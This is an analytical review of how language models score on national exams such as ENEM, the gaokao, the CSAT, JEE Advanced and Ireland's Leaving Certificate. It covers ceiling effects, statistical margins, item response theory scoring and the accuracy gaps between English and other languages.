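*M3Exam* (Zhang, Aljunied and colleagues, 2023) sorts 12,317 official exam questions in nine languages into three educational levels, which makes it possible to compare exams from the same stage of schooling. GPT-4 struggled most in languages with little available text and in those that don't use the Latin alphabet. But each country sets its own questions, so a low score in one language could also mean that its exam was harder. Matching school levels only partly solves this, because exams for the same level can still differ in difficulty, as the SAT and the gaokao do.

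Within one country, early models usually did worse at higher levels. *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia* (2023) reports these scores for GPT-3.5:

| Level | Science | Social science | Indonesian language | Civics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 76.3% | 84.6% | 74.7% | 64.6% |
| Junior secondary | 67.8% | 73.1% | 61.8% | 65.2% |
| Senior secondary | 52.8% | 63.5% | 55.1% | 65.4% |
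| University entrance | 43.7% | 48.2% | 42.3% | – |

Scores in the three main subjects fell by more than 30 points between primary school and university entrance, but civics scores stayed level. *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* (2025) reports a similar pattern for questions about the Korean language. Models did best on a mock exam for first-year high-school students, steadily worse in later grades and worst on the CSAT.

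School level is still only a rough guide to how hard a question will be for a model. *KMMLU* (2024), a Korean benchmark, found that models scored about the same on questions most people got right as on questions most people got wrong. It also cites an older result in which GPT-3 scored 35.0% on college mathematics and 29.9% on elementary mathematics. That result is weak evidence because both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The Korean result is more convincing because the pattern holds across many questions.

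### When almost every answer is right

A test stops distinguishing between models when most of them approach full marks. This ceiling effect was already visible in early 2025, when GPT-4.1 and o3 scored less than 3 points apart on MMLU but more than 16 points apart on GPQA Diamond.

Near the ceiling, a few bad questions can decide the ranking. Suppose a 180-item benchmark contains three items with the wrong official answer, perhaps because a program lost a superscript when it extracted the text:

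| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 177 sound items | 177 marked correct | 175 marked correct |
| 3 faulty items | 0 marked correct | 3 marked correct |
| Total | 177 (98.3%) | 178 (98.9%) |

Model A solved every sound item but was marked wrong on the three faulty ones. Model B made two real mistakes and still came first because its answers matched the faulty key. They may have matched by luck, or because Model B had memorised the key. Contamination can therefore be especially misleading among top scorers, where one or two points change the ranking.

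Strong models can help find questions with wrong official answers. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a benchmark built from Polish national exams, suggests using language models to check questions before an exam, since an unexpected change in the models' scores may point to a wrong official answer. Benchmark builders could apply the same idea to single questions by having a person check any question on which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. The models may share a misconception, so their agreement doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong.

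### How much one exam can tell apart

Chance also matters more when the differences are small. For an accuracy p on n items, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model with 95% accuracy, this gives:

| Test | Items | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One year of AIME (two papers) | 30 | ±7.8 points |
| One ENEM area | 45 | ±6.4 points |
| All of ENEM's multiple-choice items | 180 | ±3.2 points |
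| Alvorada-Bench | 4,515 | ±0.6 points |

The formula is only approximate for scores near 100%. For a model that answers 43 of 45 items correctly, it gives an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better at extremes, gives a range of 85% to 99%.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they take the same exam, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is like a coin toss. The chance that the same model gets all of them right is about 6% for five questions and about 3% (2 × 0.5⁶) for six. To meet the usual 5% standard, one model must therefore get at least six questions right that the other gets wrong, even if the reverse never happens.

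One exam can reliably separate two models only if one of them gets at least six questions wrong that the other gets right. It therefore cannot separate two models that each make five mistakes or fewer, however long it is. On ENEM, which has 180 questions, this applies to any two models that both score 97.2% or higher. In a single area with 45 questions, it applies to any two that both score at least 88.9%. Many published rankings of strong models on one exam paper depend on differences of fewer than six questions.

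### What still separated models in 2026

Multiple-choice exams could still distinguish strong models from weaker ones in 2026. On the 13 Brazilian exams in the Sabiá-4 report, Laitz and colleagues found scores from 76.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, to 95.0% for Gemini 3 Pro at high effort. The set includes professional exams as well as ENEM, so it doesn't show how well ENEM alone separates models. On November's CSAT, a paid chatbot got a perfect mathematics score, while a free one answered 32 of 46 questions correctly. Neither result suggests that these exams can rank the strongest models of late 2026. Written papers can separate leading models better, as the wide gap between their scores on the University of Tokyo's world history essays showed.

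The English tests have much the same problem. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, scored 8.6%. OpenAI's o4-mini, released nine months later, scored 93.4% without tools, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches o3 and o4-mini*. The best scores that Epoch AI, a research group, lists are now 97% on GPQA Diamond and 100% on a mock AIME. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, is harder, and the best score on it is 36%. But GPT-4.1 Nano scores 0% on it, so CritPt would not help compare that model with other weak ones.

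For Portuguese, Laitz and colleagues used longer tasks. One benchmark uses the second stage of Brazil's bar exam, in which candidates answer essay questions and draft legal documents. Another uses the exams for new judges, which require an essay, a civil judgment and a criminal judgment. The larger models scored between 4.49 and 7.79 out of 10 on the judges' exams.

In another test, models had to use software in Portuguese to buy football tickets, pay bills and find information online. Some models with similar exam scores performed very differently on these tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84.0% and 83.0% on the 13 exams, but 40.5 and 77.3 on the software tasks.

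Two of the four software tests also use a stricter score, the estimated chance that a model succeeds three times in a row:

three-in-a-row score = (success rate)³

Under this formula, a model that succeeds 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that succeeds 99% of the time scores 97%, so a 4-point difference becomes 11 points. The same formula could widen the gaps between strong models' exam scores if each model answered every question several times. It would reward consistency, which matters to anyone who relies on a model's first answer, but it wouldn't make the questions harder.

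## What changes when models are marked the way students are?

ENEM's official scores depend on which questions a candidate answers correctly as well as how many. Researchers who scored language models this way found that models with almost the same overall accuracy could have mathematics scores two standard deviations apart. Two models with identical accuracy in a subject could still score half a standard deviation apart in it. But the method assumes that an examinee who can answer hard questions can also answer easy ones, which is usually true of students but less reliably true of models.

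### How item response theory works

Accuracy counts every item equally. Item response theory (IRT) instead looks for the level of ability that best explains a candidate's whole pattern of right and wrong answers. ENEM uses a version with three parameters per item, which gives the chance P that a candidate answers the item correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The candidate's ability, θ (theta), is measured in standard deviations above or below the average of a reference group. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale. Its discrimination, a, controls how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes b. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that someone with very little ability gets the item right.

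On an item with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.2, a candidate at θ = 1 has ability equal to the item's difficulty, so the chance of success is 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 2, or 60%. An average candidate, at θ = 0, has a chance of 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ (1 + e²), or about 30%.

| Ability (θ) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 21% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 99% |

This item separates candidates very well between θ = 0 and θ = 2, but almost not at all between −2 and −1, where everyone is guessing. With a = 0.5, the chance of a right answer would rise only from 50% at θ = 0 to 70% at θ = 2, so a right answer would be weaker evidence of ability.

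The Rasch model is a simpler relative that gives every item the same discrimination and ignores guessing:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Under the Rasch model, everyone who gets the same number of items right on the same paper receives the same ability estimate. ENEM uses a different formula, so candidates with the same number of correct answers can get different scores.

### From answers to an ENEM score

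Inep tries items out on students before the exam to estimate a, b and c. Inep's *Entenda a sua nota no Enem* (2012), a guide for candidates, explains the scale. A score of 500 is the average of the public-school students who finished secondary school in 2009 and took that year's exam, and 100 points is one standard deviation:

ENEM score = 500 + 100 × θ

Each of the four multiple-choice areas has its own scale and score. The guide gives the example of two candidates who each answer five of ten questions correctly. The one who gets the easy questions right scores 480, while the one who gets hard questions right and easy ones wrong scores 310. Inep reasons that knowledge builds up in order, so someone who fails the easy questions probably guessed the hard ones. A correct answer still never lowers a score, so guessing is always better than leaving a blank.

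A smaller invented example shows where such a gap comes from. A test has two easy items (b = −1) and two hard ones (b = 1), all with a = 2 and c = 0.2. For each possible ability, one multiplies together the chances of the four answers the candidate gave. This product, L(θ), is the likelihood of the whole pattern. The estimate is an average of all possible abilities, weighted by that likelihood and by how common each ability is among students, f(θ), which Inep takes from the 2009 group:

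estimated θ = Σ θ × L(θ) × f(θ) ÷ Σ L(θ) × f(θ)

| Candidate | Easy items | Hard items | Estimated θ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both right | Both wrong | −0.08 | 492 |
| B | Both wrong | Both right | −1.30 | 370 |

Candidate B is more likely to be a weak candidate who got lucky than a strong one who slipped on easy items. Someone at θ = 1.5 would miss both easy items only about three times in 100,000, while someone at θ = −1.5 would guess both hard items correctly about 4% of the time. Even so, the score of 370 fits B's answers poorly. A candidate with exactly that ability would produce B's answers about 1% of the time, whereas a candidate with A's estimated ability would produce A's answers 41% of the time.

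Few students answer like B. Inep says that IRT does not greatly change how candidates rank, and that its practical benefits include fewer ties. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023) likewise found that most of the variation in ENEM scores follows the share of correct answers. One exception in the guide is a candidate who got 40 of the 45 languages items right in 2011 and was surprised to score only 658.2, when a perfect paper was worth 795.5. The guide explains that some of the five missed items were probably very easy.

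IRT also makes papers of different difficulty comparable. In 2011 a candidate with 15 correct answers in mathematics scored 504.0 and one with 24 in human sciences scored 507.0, both close to the 2009 average. The mathematics paper was easier in 2011 than in 2010, so candidates needed more correct answers for the same score. Official scoring could therefore help explain results like DeepSeek-R1's, whose accuracy in ENEM mathematics varied widely from year to year. If the papers differed in difficulty for the model as they did for students, its IRT scores would vary less than its accuracy.

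### Why a perfect paper says little about the top

A candidate who answers everything correctly does not get 1,000. The highest possible score depends on the items in the paper, and in 2011 it varied a good deal between areas:

| Area | Score for 45 correct answers |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 953.0 |
| Natural sciences | 867.2 |
| Languages | 795.5 |
| Human sciences | 793.1 |

Suppose an exam had 45 items like the first example, with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.2. A candidate at θ = 3 would get all of them right 52% of the time, compared with 91% at θ = 4 and 99% at θ = 5. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence against average ability but can hardly distinguish θ = 4 from θ = 5.

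The answers alone set no upper limit on the estimate, so the limit comes from f(θ), the assumption about how common each level of ability is. The perfect paper in this example gets about 780 if the candidate is assumed to come from a group with an average of 500, and about 830 if the group's average is 700. The first assumption is reasonable for a student because most candidates are ordinary school leavers, but a language model has no obvious population to belong to. A perfect score shows that a model has reached the top of the exam, but its mark partly reflects how rare very able teenagers are.

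This adds to the ceiling effect in ordinary accuracy. IRT can rank models that make a few mistakes because it accounts for which questions they got wrong, but it gives every perfect paper the same score.

### Official scoring applied to ten models

*Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory* is the main attempt to put models on ENEM's own scale. Taschetto and Fileto gave ten models the 2022 and 2023 exams, recorded each answer as right or wrong, and combined the results with Inep's official parameters. They used the same kind of averaging that Inep uses for students. The clearest result concerns two models whose totals differ by one question:

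| Area | DeepSeek R1: correct | DeepSeek R1: θ | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 38 of 45 | 1.17 | 42 of 45 | 1.75 |
| Human sciences | 37 of 45 | 1.15 | 43 of 45 | 1.94 |
| Natural sciences | 30 of 45 | 1.72 | 36 of 45 | 1.74 |
| Mathematics | 30 of 44 | 1.71 | 13 of 44 | −0.30 |
| Total | 135 of 179 | | 134 of 179 | |

In mathematics the gap is two standard deviations, or about 671 versus 470 on the ENEM scale. Taschetto and Fileto also fitted a statistical model that estimates all four abilities together, using students' answers to learn how the areas relate. This gave mathematics scores of 1.69 and −0.42, a slightly larger gap. No language model's estimate in any area changed by more than 0.12 between the two methods, so the more complicated one added little.

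Accuracy alone shows the mathematics gap, at 68% against 30%. The effect of IRT is clearer when two models have the same accuracy within a subject. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini each missed one human sciences question out of 45, but o1 scored 1.96 and o3-mini 2.46. In natural sciences both answered 42 of 45 correctly, but o1 scored 2.31 and o3-mini 2.59. The scores differ because the models missed different questions, and a mistake on an easy item with high discrimination lowers the score far more than a mistake on a hard one.

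A half-point gap that depends on two mistakes, one by each model, is fragile, because a misread answer letter could produce it. Rubini fitted the three-parameter model to several years of ENEM and found that some items do not fit it and that the exam's precision varies along the score scale in a way that suits only university selection. Researchers comparing strong models most need precision near the top of the scale, where an exam usually has the fewest informative items.

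Some of the results also look wrong. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 0.92 in mathematics with 12 correct answers out of 44, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick scored −0.52 with 14. A few lucky choices could not plausibly explain that difference. DeepSeek R1 got 67% in natural sciences, but Bender and colleagues got 76% and 88% on the same two exams from a much smaller version of the model. The program that extracted the answers may have missed some of them.

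GPT-4o's weak mathematics may be partly due to the prompt. Taschetto and Fileto describe one prompt with worked solutions and one without, but don't specify which produced their main results. GPT-4 had done far better on ENEM mathematics when it could write out its working. IRT can't correct for this because it starts from a list of right and wrong answers. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model lacked the ability, couldn't write out its working or replied in a format the program couldn't read.

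### Do models find the same questions hard?

IRT scores for models depend on parameters that Inep estimated from students. If a question that students find easy is hard for models, its difficulty parameter, b, is wrong for models, and the score loses its usual meaning. *GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found a very weak relationship between how difficult questions are for humans and how well models answer them.

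The researchers used the June 2024 gaokao and tested only models released before it, including GPT-4o, Mistral's Mixtral, and the Chinese models Qwen2-72B, Yi-34B and GLM-4. The models answered both written and multiple-choice questions. For each question, the researchers compared the share of marks a model earned with the question's estimated difficulty.

Under the Rasch model, that share should fall steadily as questions get harder. Instead, models often scored about as well on the last questions of a paper as on the first, and their scores varied widely among questions of similar difficulty. The fitted curve had an R² of −0.23. This statistic compares the curve's errors with those of a much cruder prediction:

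R² = 1 − (squared errors of the curve ÷ squared errors of always predicting the average)

A perfect fit gives 1, and a curve that predicts no better than the average gives 0. The Rasch curve's value was −0.23, meaning its squared errors were 23% larger than if the researchers had ignored difficulty and always predicted the average.

That is a poor fit, but a single examinee would never get an R² close to 1. Suppose a student follows the Rasch model exactly and takes items spread evenly from two units easier than the student's ability to two units harder. If each item is marked right or wrong, R² would average only about 0.24, because success on any one item is still partly chance. Partial marks on written answers allow a better fit. Guessing on multiple-choice questions makes the fit worse, since the Rasch model does not account for guessing.

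A more serious weakness is how Lei and colleagues measured difficulty. They had no student answers, so they combined expert ratings with judgements by language models, which compared questions in pairs. They used Elo, a rating system from chess, to turn the comparisons into a scale. The ratings agreed closely, with correlations of up to 0.94, but both teachers and models can misjudge what students will find hard. The poor fit could come from models failing in an unusual order, from bad difficulty ratings, or from both. A comparison with real students on the same questions would have helped separate these explanations.

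Brazil's data avoid this problem because Inep estimates difficulty from students' answers. The data can also be used to check how well models judge difficulty. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) tests ten models on a benchmark built from the official parameters of 1,031 ENEM items.

In a further analysis, Lei and colleagues replaced the difficulty ratings with the number of tokens that o1, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, used on each question. R² rose to 0.10, so models evidently tended to lose marks on questions where o1 used more tokens. The better fit comes from using a measure of difficulty taken from a model, so it doesn't show that o1's own mistakes followed the difficulty that students experience.

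The closest evidence on newer models, from the November 2025 CSAT, suggests the opposite. The 24 models that Pyeon and colleagues tested, many of them reasoning models, did much worse on four-point mathematics questions than on those worth less, so their failures roughly matched the examiners' view of difficulty. That study covered only mathematics, where answers are simply right or wrong, whereas GAOKAO-Eval covered nearly all subjects and included essays. Reasoning may have reduced the careless mistakes on easy questions that were common in 2024, or models' failures may always have followed difficulty more closely in mathematics than in other subjects. Repeating GAOKAO-Eval's analysis with current models and difficulty ratings based on student results would resolve much of this uncertainty, though models that get nearly everything right leave few mistakes to analyse.

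### How examiners marked the written answers

For the written questions, 54 experienced gaokao examiners marked the models' answers without knowing that a machine had produced them. At least three examiners marked each answer, and the final mark was the average of their scores. When they disagreed strongly, the researchers had the answer marked again. The answers were typed, so handwriting could not affect the marks. Lei and colleagues estimate that it can change a Chinese essay's mark by one or two points.

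The examiners found some unusual mistakes. In one geometry answer, a model used an argument about parallel lines to conclude that two lines were perpendicular. Another answer reached the correct result despite errors in the intermediate steps. One model invented a classical Chinese poem, and another copied out a whole passage when the question required a short summary. Such answers are awkward to mark, because a teacher who gives credit for method will mark down a correct result with faulty steps, while one who looks mainly at the result may not notice the errors.

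Lei and colleagues conclude that teachers disagree more about models' answers than about students'. They base this on an "inconsistent score rate", the share of marks more than one standard deviation from the mean. The rate they report is over 32%, with values of up to 41% in politics and often below 20% in physics.

These figures can't support the conclusion. In any bell-shaped set of marks, about 32% lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, however closely the markers agree. If every teacher's mark moved twice as far from the average, the standard deviation would also double and the rate would stay the same. The researchers also don't report the rate for student scripts. It would be more useful to count how often model and student essays trigger ENEM's rule for calling in a third marker, which would show directly whether the models' essays are harder to mark.

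### Do models answer like any group of students?

Two examinees who each get 36 of 45 questions right have the same accuracy, whether they miss the same nine questions or completely different ones. Locatelli and colleagues compared individual answers on the 2022 ENEM from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a Brazilian chatbot trained on Portuguese text, with those of students at eight socioeconomic levels.

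For every question, they calculated the share of students in each group who chose each option. They then needed a similar spread of answers from each model. OpenAI's interface provides the probability that a GPT model assigns to each letter. MariTalk's does not, so they had it answer every question 100 times. They compared the two spreads with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap:

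distance = √(½ Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q ÷ m))

Here p is the model's probability for an option, q is the share of students who chose it, and m is the average of the two. The sums run over all the options.

No group's answers closely matched any model's. GPT-3.5's answers were the closest to the students' in every subject, even though it was usually the least accurate of the three models. Locatelli and colleagues attribute this to its lower confidence. On average, it gave its top answer a probability of 75%, compared with 83% for MariTalk and 90% for GPT-4.

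A model's confidence strongly affects how closely it appears to match students. Suppose 40% of students choose the right option on a question and 15% choose each of the other four. A model that gives the right option a probability of 90% and divides the rest evenly is at a distance of 0.46 from the students' distribution, while one that gives it 75% is at a distance of 0.30. Both models give the same answer the highest probability, and the second seems more human only because it is less confident.

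The finding that models resemble no group of students does not rule out that a model answers much like some individual student. A group's answers are spread across the options because its members disagree, while a single student chooses one option per question. A confident student would therefore also differ greatly from any group's spread, including that of the student's own group.

A second analysis compared models with individuals. For each student, Locatelli and colleagues calculated the average probability that a model would give the same answers. The richest groups seemed closest to the models in every area except mathematics, which might suggest a bias towards wealthier students. But nearly all of this came from accuracy, since examinees who both choose the right option automatically agree. For GPT-4 the relationship was roughly:

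expected agreement = 0.08 + 0.75 × student's accuracy

A student with 40% accuracy would agree with GPT-4 on about 38% of questions, and one with 80% accuracy on about 68%. For GPT-3.5, the student's accuracy explained 89% of the variation in agreement, and adding socioeconomic level did not increase that share.

It is still unknown whether models and students make the same mistakes. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model, on the questions it got wrong, chose the most common wrong answer among students. A model that did may share students' misconceptions, while one that picked options hardly any student would choose is failing for some other reason. Inep's data contain all the student information needed for this test.

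The models' essays differed more plainly from students' essays. Each of the three models wrote 100 essays on the 2022 topic, the challenges of valuing Brazil's traditional communities and peoples. A simple program that looked only at which words an essay contained could tell the three models and the human writers apart with 98% accuracy. The human essays averaged 40 words per sentence, compared with 33 for GPT-4 and 30 for MariTalk. Although MariTalk was trained on Portuguese, its essays were further from the human ones than the other models' essays were on many such measures.

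Nobody marked the models' essays, so their differences from the human essays don't show that they were worse. The human sample was also small and unusual, with 27 essays that had earned full marks and 34 practice essays from a website. Some of the differences may come from the prompts, half of which included an instruction to mention books and philosophers. "Book" and "philosopher" were among the words that best identified GPT-4.

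### When is a model "better than students"?

Taschetto and Fileto's student data provide a better baseline for this claim than the group figures Godoy used. The 665,421 candidates in their data averaged 39.8% across the four areas. Locatelli and colleagues' table lists the poorest of its eight groups at 47%, above the average for all candidates, which is further evidence that the table's figures are not really average scores.

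GPT-4o's total accuracy on ENEM was 75%, far above the average candidate's. In mathematics it scored 30%, below the candidates' average of 34%, so its overall lead did not mean that it was better at school mathematics, at least under the conditions of that test.

Few students have such uneven results. Using data from the 2017 exam, *Multidimensional Bayesian IRT Model for Hierarchical Latent Structures* (2020) estimated a correlation of 0.62 between ability in languages and in human sciences, and 0.75 between languages and natural sciences. A student who does very well in one area is therefore likely to be above average in the others, so an overall score is a fair summary. A model's overall score may average two very different levels, so models should be compared with students area by area.

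OpenAI's o3 passes that test. On the official scale, its four scores range from 2.22 in languages to 2.69 in human sciences. If abilities follow a bell curve, even the lowest is above almost 99% of the 2009 reference group. o3 answered 98% of languages questions correctly and 84% of mathematics questions, but it scored higher in mathematics, at 2.63. Students find the mathematics items harder, so the exam can measure higher levels of ability there, whereas a nearly perfect languages paper is already close to the maximum score. The scores show how o3 compares with students in each area, but they can't establish that it is better at mathematics than at reading Portuguese.

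A model that ranks high among students also can't necessarily do everything most students can. It might score above 99% of candidates and still miss a question that 80% of them answered correctly. Such failures hardly affect accuracy, and an IRT score includes them only as a deduction. A separate list of these questions, with the share of students who got each one right, would show where the model fails at things most students can do.

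## Do models answer worse because the question is not in English?

Models usually do answer worse when the question is not in English, but the size of the loss depends on the model and the language. On exam questions that exist in two languages, the best models of 2024 and 2025 scored within about four percentage points of their English scores in Spanish or Hindi. Many weaker models lost 7 to 17 points in Hindi. In Irish, where models had to write out their answers, even strong ones lost 13 to 20 points. Faulty translations and the way researchers extract the answers explain part of some gaps.

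### Comparing the same question in two languages

If a model scores 90% on an American exam and 75% on a Korean one, the gap could arise because the model has trouble with Korean, because the Korean exam is harder, or because it covers topics the model knows less about. GPT-4's 44-point gap between SAT and gaokao mathematics, for example, probably came more from content than from language.

Comparing two languages within one country doesn't necessarily show whether the language itself lowers scores. In 2026, 73.1% of applicants took Kazakhstan's national entrance test in Kazakh, 26.8% in Russian and 383 people in English (Orda.kz, *How Did Students Perform in Kazakhstan's 2026 University Entrance Exams?*). *KazMMLU* (Togmanov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) reports that models scored slightly higher on school questions in Russian than on those in Kazakh. But the two sets contain different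 questions, so the Russian ones may have been easier.

A cleaner test gives a model the same question in both languages. Questions that it gets right in both, or wrong in both, have no effect on the difference:

language gap = share right only in English − share right only in the other language

This design assumes that the correct answer is the same in both languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that medical studies tend to assume this without proving it. The assumption is safe for a quadratic equation, but less safe for a question about law or the usual treatment for an illness, because these can differ between countries.

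Translation mistakes also lower scores in the language the questions are translated into. They therefore hide some of any English advantage when the original is in Spanish, and make that advantage look larger than it is when the original is in English.

### Unpublished questions from Spain

UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, has an access course with exams for people over 25. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues, 2024) presents UNED-ACCESS 2024, a dataset of 1,003 multiple-choice questions from these exams. The questions date from 2009 to 2022 and cover 11 subjects, including biology, economics, literature and mathematics. UNED doesn't normally release the answers, so models are unlikely to have memorised many of them. Professional translators put the questions into English without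 using translation software.

Twelve models received the questions one at a time, with instructions in the same language to reply with only a letter. Some subjects have three options per question and others four, so the researchers adjusted the scores to make guessing worth 0 and a perfect result worth 1. They then averaged the 11 subjects equally. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | English | Spanish | Difference |
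|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.67 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Leniachat Gemma 2B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The best models did about equally well in English and Spanish. Claude 3 Opus answered roughly 15 more questions correctly in Spanish than in English, a difference that could be chance. The smaller models at the bottom of the table all did better in English, even Leniachat, which was designed for Spanish.

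Sánchez Salido and colleagues report that the gap reaches 37% for the smallest model, but this is the difference of 0.04 divided by the Spanish score of 0.11. On a four-option test, that difference is only about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Dividing by the Spanish score also makes the same difference look larger for a weak model than for a strong one. The researchers found a correlation of −0.87 between a model's English score and its relative gap. The correlation with the absolute gap is about −0.71, so weaker models still tend to lose more in Spanish, though the pattern is less strong than the percentages suggest.

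Five of the 12 models did better in Spanish, but this doesn't mean they know Spanish better than English. The English translations may contain awkward phrases, and the models are more likely to have seen some of the questions in Spanish. The researchers occasionally found scanned exams online, usually from exam-preparation academies, with the right answers highlighted in pen. Both problems favour Spanish, so the models' true advantage in English may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

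Some questions in the English version also remain partly in Spanish. One asks which of four sentences uses accents correctly, so the sentences can't be translated. Spanish language is one of the 11 subjects, so a small part of the "English" score measures knowledge of Spanish.

As a check, the researchers gave the same models 2,822 MMLU questions from ten school subjects. Their scores on these correlated at 0.98 with their scores on the translated UNED questions. The translation evidently didn't change the models' ranking, though it could have lowered all their scores by a similar amount.

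### An early test with ENEM

Small open models showed a clearer advantage in English in 2023. In *Benchmarking quantized LLaMa-based models on the Brazilian Secondary School Exam*, Santos and Campelo (2023) tested ten models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, compressed to run on a home computer, on 1,006 text-only ENEM questions from exams between 2010 and 2022. They used Google Translate to produce the English versions.

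The best model, Llama 2 13B, scored 46.8% in Portuguese and 49.3% in English. The difference is about 25 questions and could be partly luck. But nine of the ten models did better in English, and Vicuna 7B improved from 32.7% to 39.9%. The exception was Alpaca 13B, which fell from 40.0% to 33.9%.

The results are now mainly of historical interest, and several of the models could barely do the task. Some scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, and many chose option A far too often, so their scores depended partly on how often A was correct. The English translations also had errors, such as "Chelices and pedipalpos" for "chelicerae and pedipalps" in a sample question about spiders. Vicuna did better in English despite such errors, so its real disadvantage in Portuguese may have been larger than seven points.

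### India's entrance exams

JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, officially presents every question in English and Hindi, so researchers do not need to translate it. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *mmJEE-Eval*, collected 1,460 images of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from the 2019 to 2025 exams, about half in each language. They gave each image to each of 17 models ten times.

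For many of the models, they report how often both versions were right, how often only one was, and how often neither was. Adding the relevant shares gives a model's accuracy in each language:

| Model | English | Hindi | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 83.3% | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.0% | 81.7% | 1.3 points |
| o3 | 81.4% | 78.6% | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 83.3% | −4.0 points |
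| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.7% | 46.3% | 9.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 26.5% | 6.8 points |
| InternVL3 78B | 29.2% | 15.2% | 14.0 points |
| InternVL3.5 30B | 27.2% | 10.4% | 16.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 12.2% | 9.5% | 2.7 points |

Mukherjee and Ghosh label these as results for the 2025 exam, but they match the models' scores on all seven years.

The four strongest models have small gaps between their English and Hindi accuracy, though a small gap can still mean noticeably more mistakes. GPT-5 got about 13% of the questions wrong in English and 17% in Hindi. Qwen2.5-VL 7B also has a small gap, but it scored close to the 8% or so expected from random answers, so it had very little accuracy to lose. The models in between lost the most.

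Model size alone doesn't explain these differences. InternVL3 78B has almost three times as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B but lost twice as many points in Hindi. When the state agency Údarás na Gaeltachta launched a leaderboard for Irish, Gemini Flash, a relatively small model, outperformed larger ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored better in Hindi than in English, which is harder to explain. Mukherjee and Ghosh suggest that this comes from the model's size and Google's training on 400 languages. They may be right, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, did slightly better in English.

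The models worked from images, so their Hindi scores also depend on how well they read Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Reading errors can lower scores sharply on this exam. When Mukherjee and Ghosh replaced the images with text from a program that garbled mathematical notation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the 2025 questions fell from about 80% to 31%. A model might therefore understand Hindi well and still lose points because it misread the page.

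Bharti, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *IndicEval*, used typed questions from JEE, the medical entrance exam NEET and India's civil-service exam. They report results for six sets of questions, five of them from the entrance exams. Giving each set equal weight produces these averages:

| Model and prompt | English | Hindi | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, question only | 76.1% | 68.4% | 7.7 points |
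| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step by step | 84.6% | 82.3% | 2.3 points |
| Llama 3 70B, question only | 71.0% | 58.0% | 13.0 points |
| Llama 3 70B, step by step | 73.4% | 68.5% | 4.8 points |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap by more than half for both models. But some of the individual changes are suspiciously large. Gemini's score on NEET chemistry in Hindi rose from 44% to 84%, and Llama's on the civil-service questions in Hindi rose from 40% to 69%. Reasoning may have helped that much, but the program that extracted the answers may also have missed many of the shorter Hindi replies.

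Bharti and colleagues also list different numbers of English and Hindi questions for most subjects, so the comparison isn't fully paired, and some of the gap could come from the choice of questions. Scores on small sets can vary a lot. On NEET physics, with only 42 questions in each language, Llama scored 64% in English and 78% in Hindi when it used step-by-step reasoning.

Models seem to lose at least as much accuracy in other Indian languages as in Hindi. On the JEE questions in *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), models averaged 41.2% in English and 34.9% in Telugu. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) reports losses of 9.8 to 24.9 points across six Indian languages, depending on the model, but its questions were machine-translated from English, which probably exaggerates the losses. In the same paper, Qwen3-VL-30B ranked first in English but fourth on average in the Indian languages.

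### Written answers in Irish

Ireland's Leaving Certificate is a harder test because students can take it in Irish or English and must write out their answers. *IRLBench* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 850 questions in both languages from the 2024 exams in 12 subjects. It leaves out the language exams, which have no parallel version. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each answer with the official marking scheme and judged it correct or incorrect.

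| Model | English | Irish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.3% | 58.4% | 12.9 points |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 55.8% | 20.4 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 46.5% | 17.9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 63.0% | 39.7% | 23.3 points |
| Aya Vision 32B | 48.4% | 2.3% | 46.1 points |
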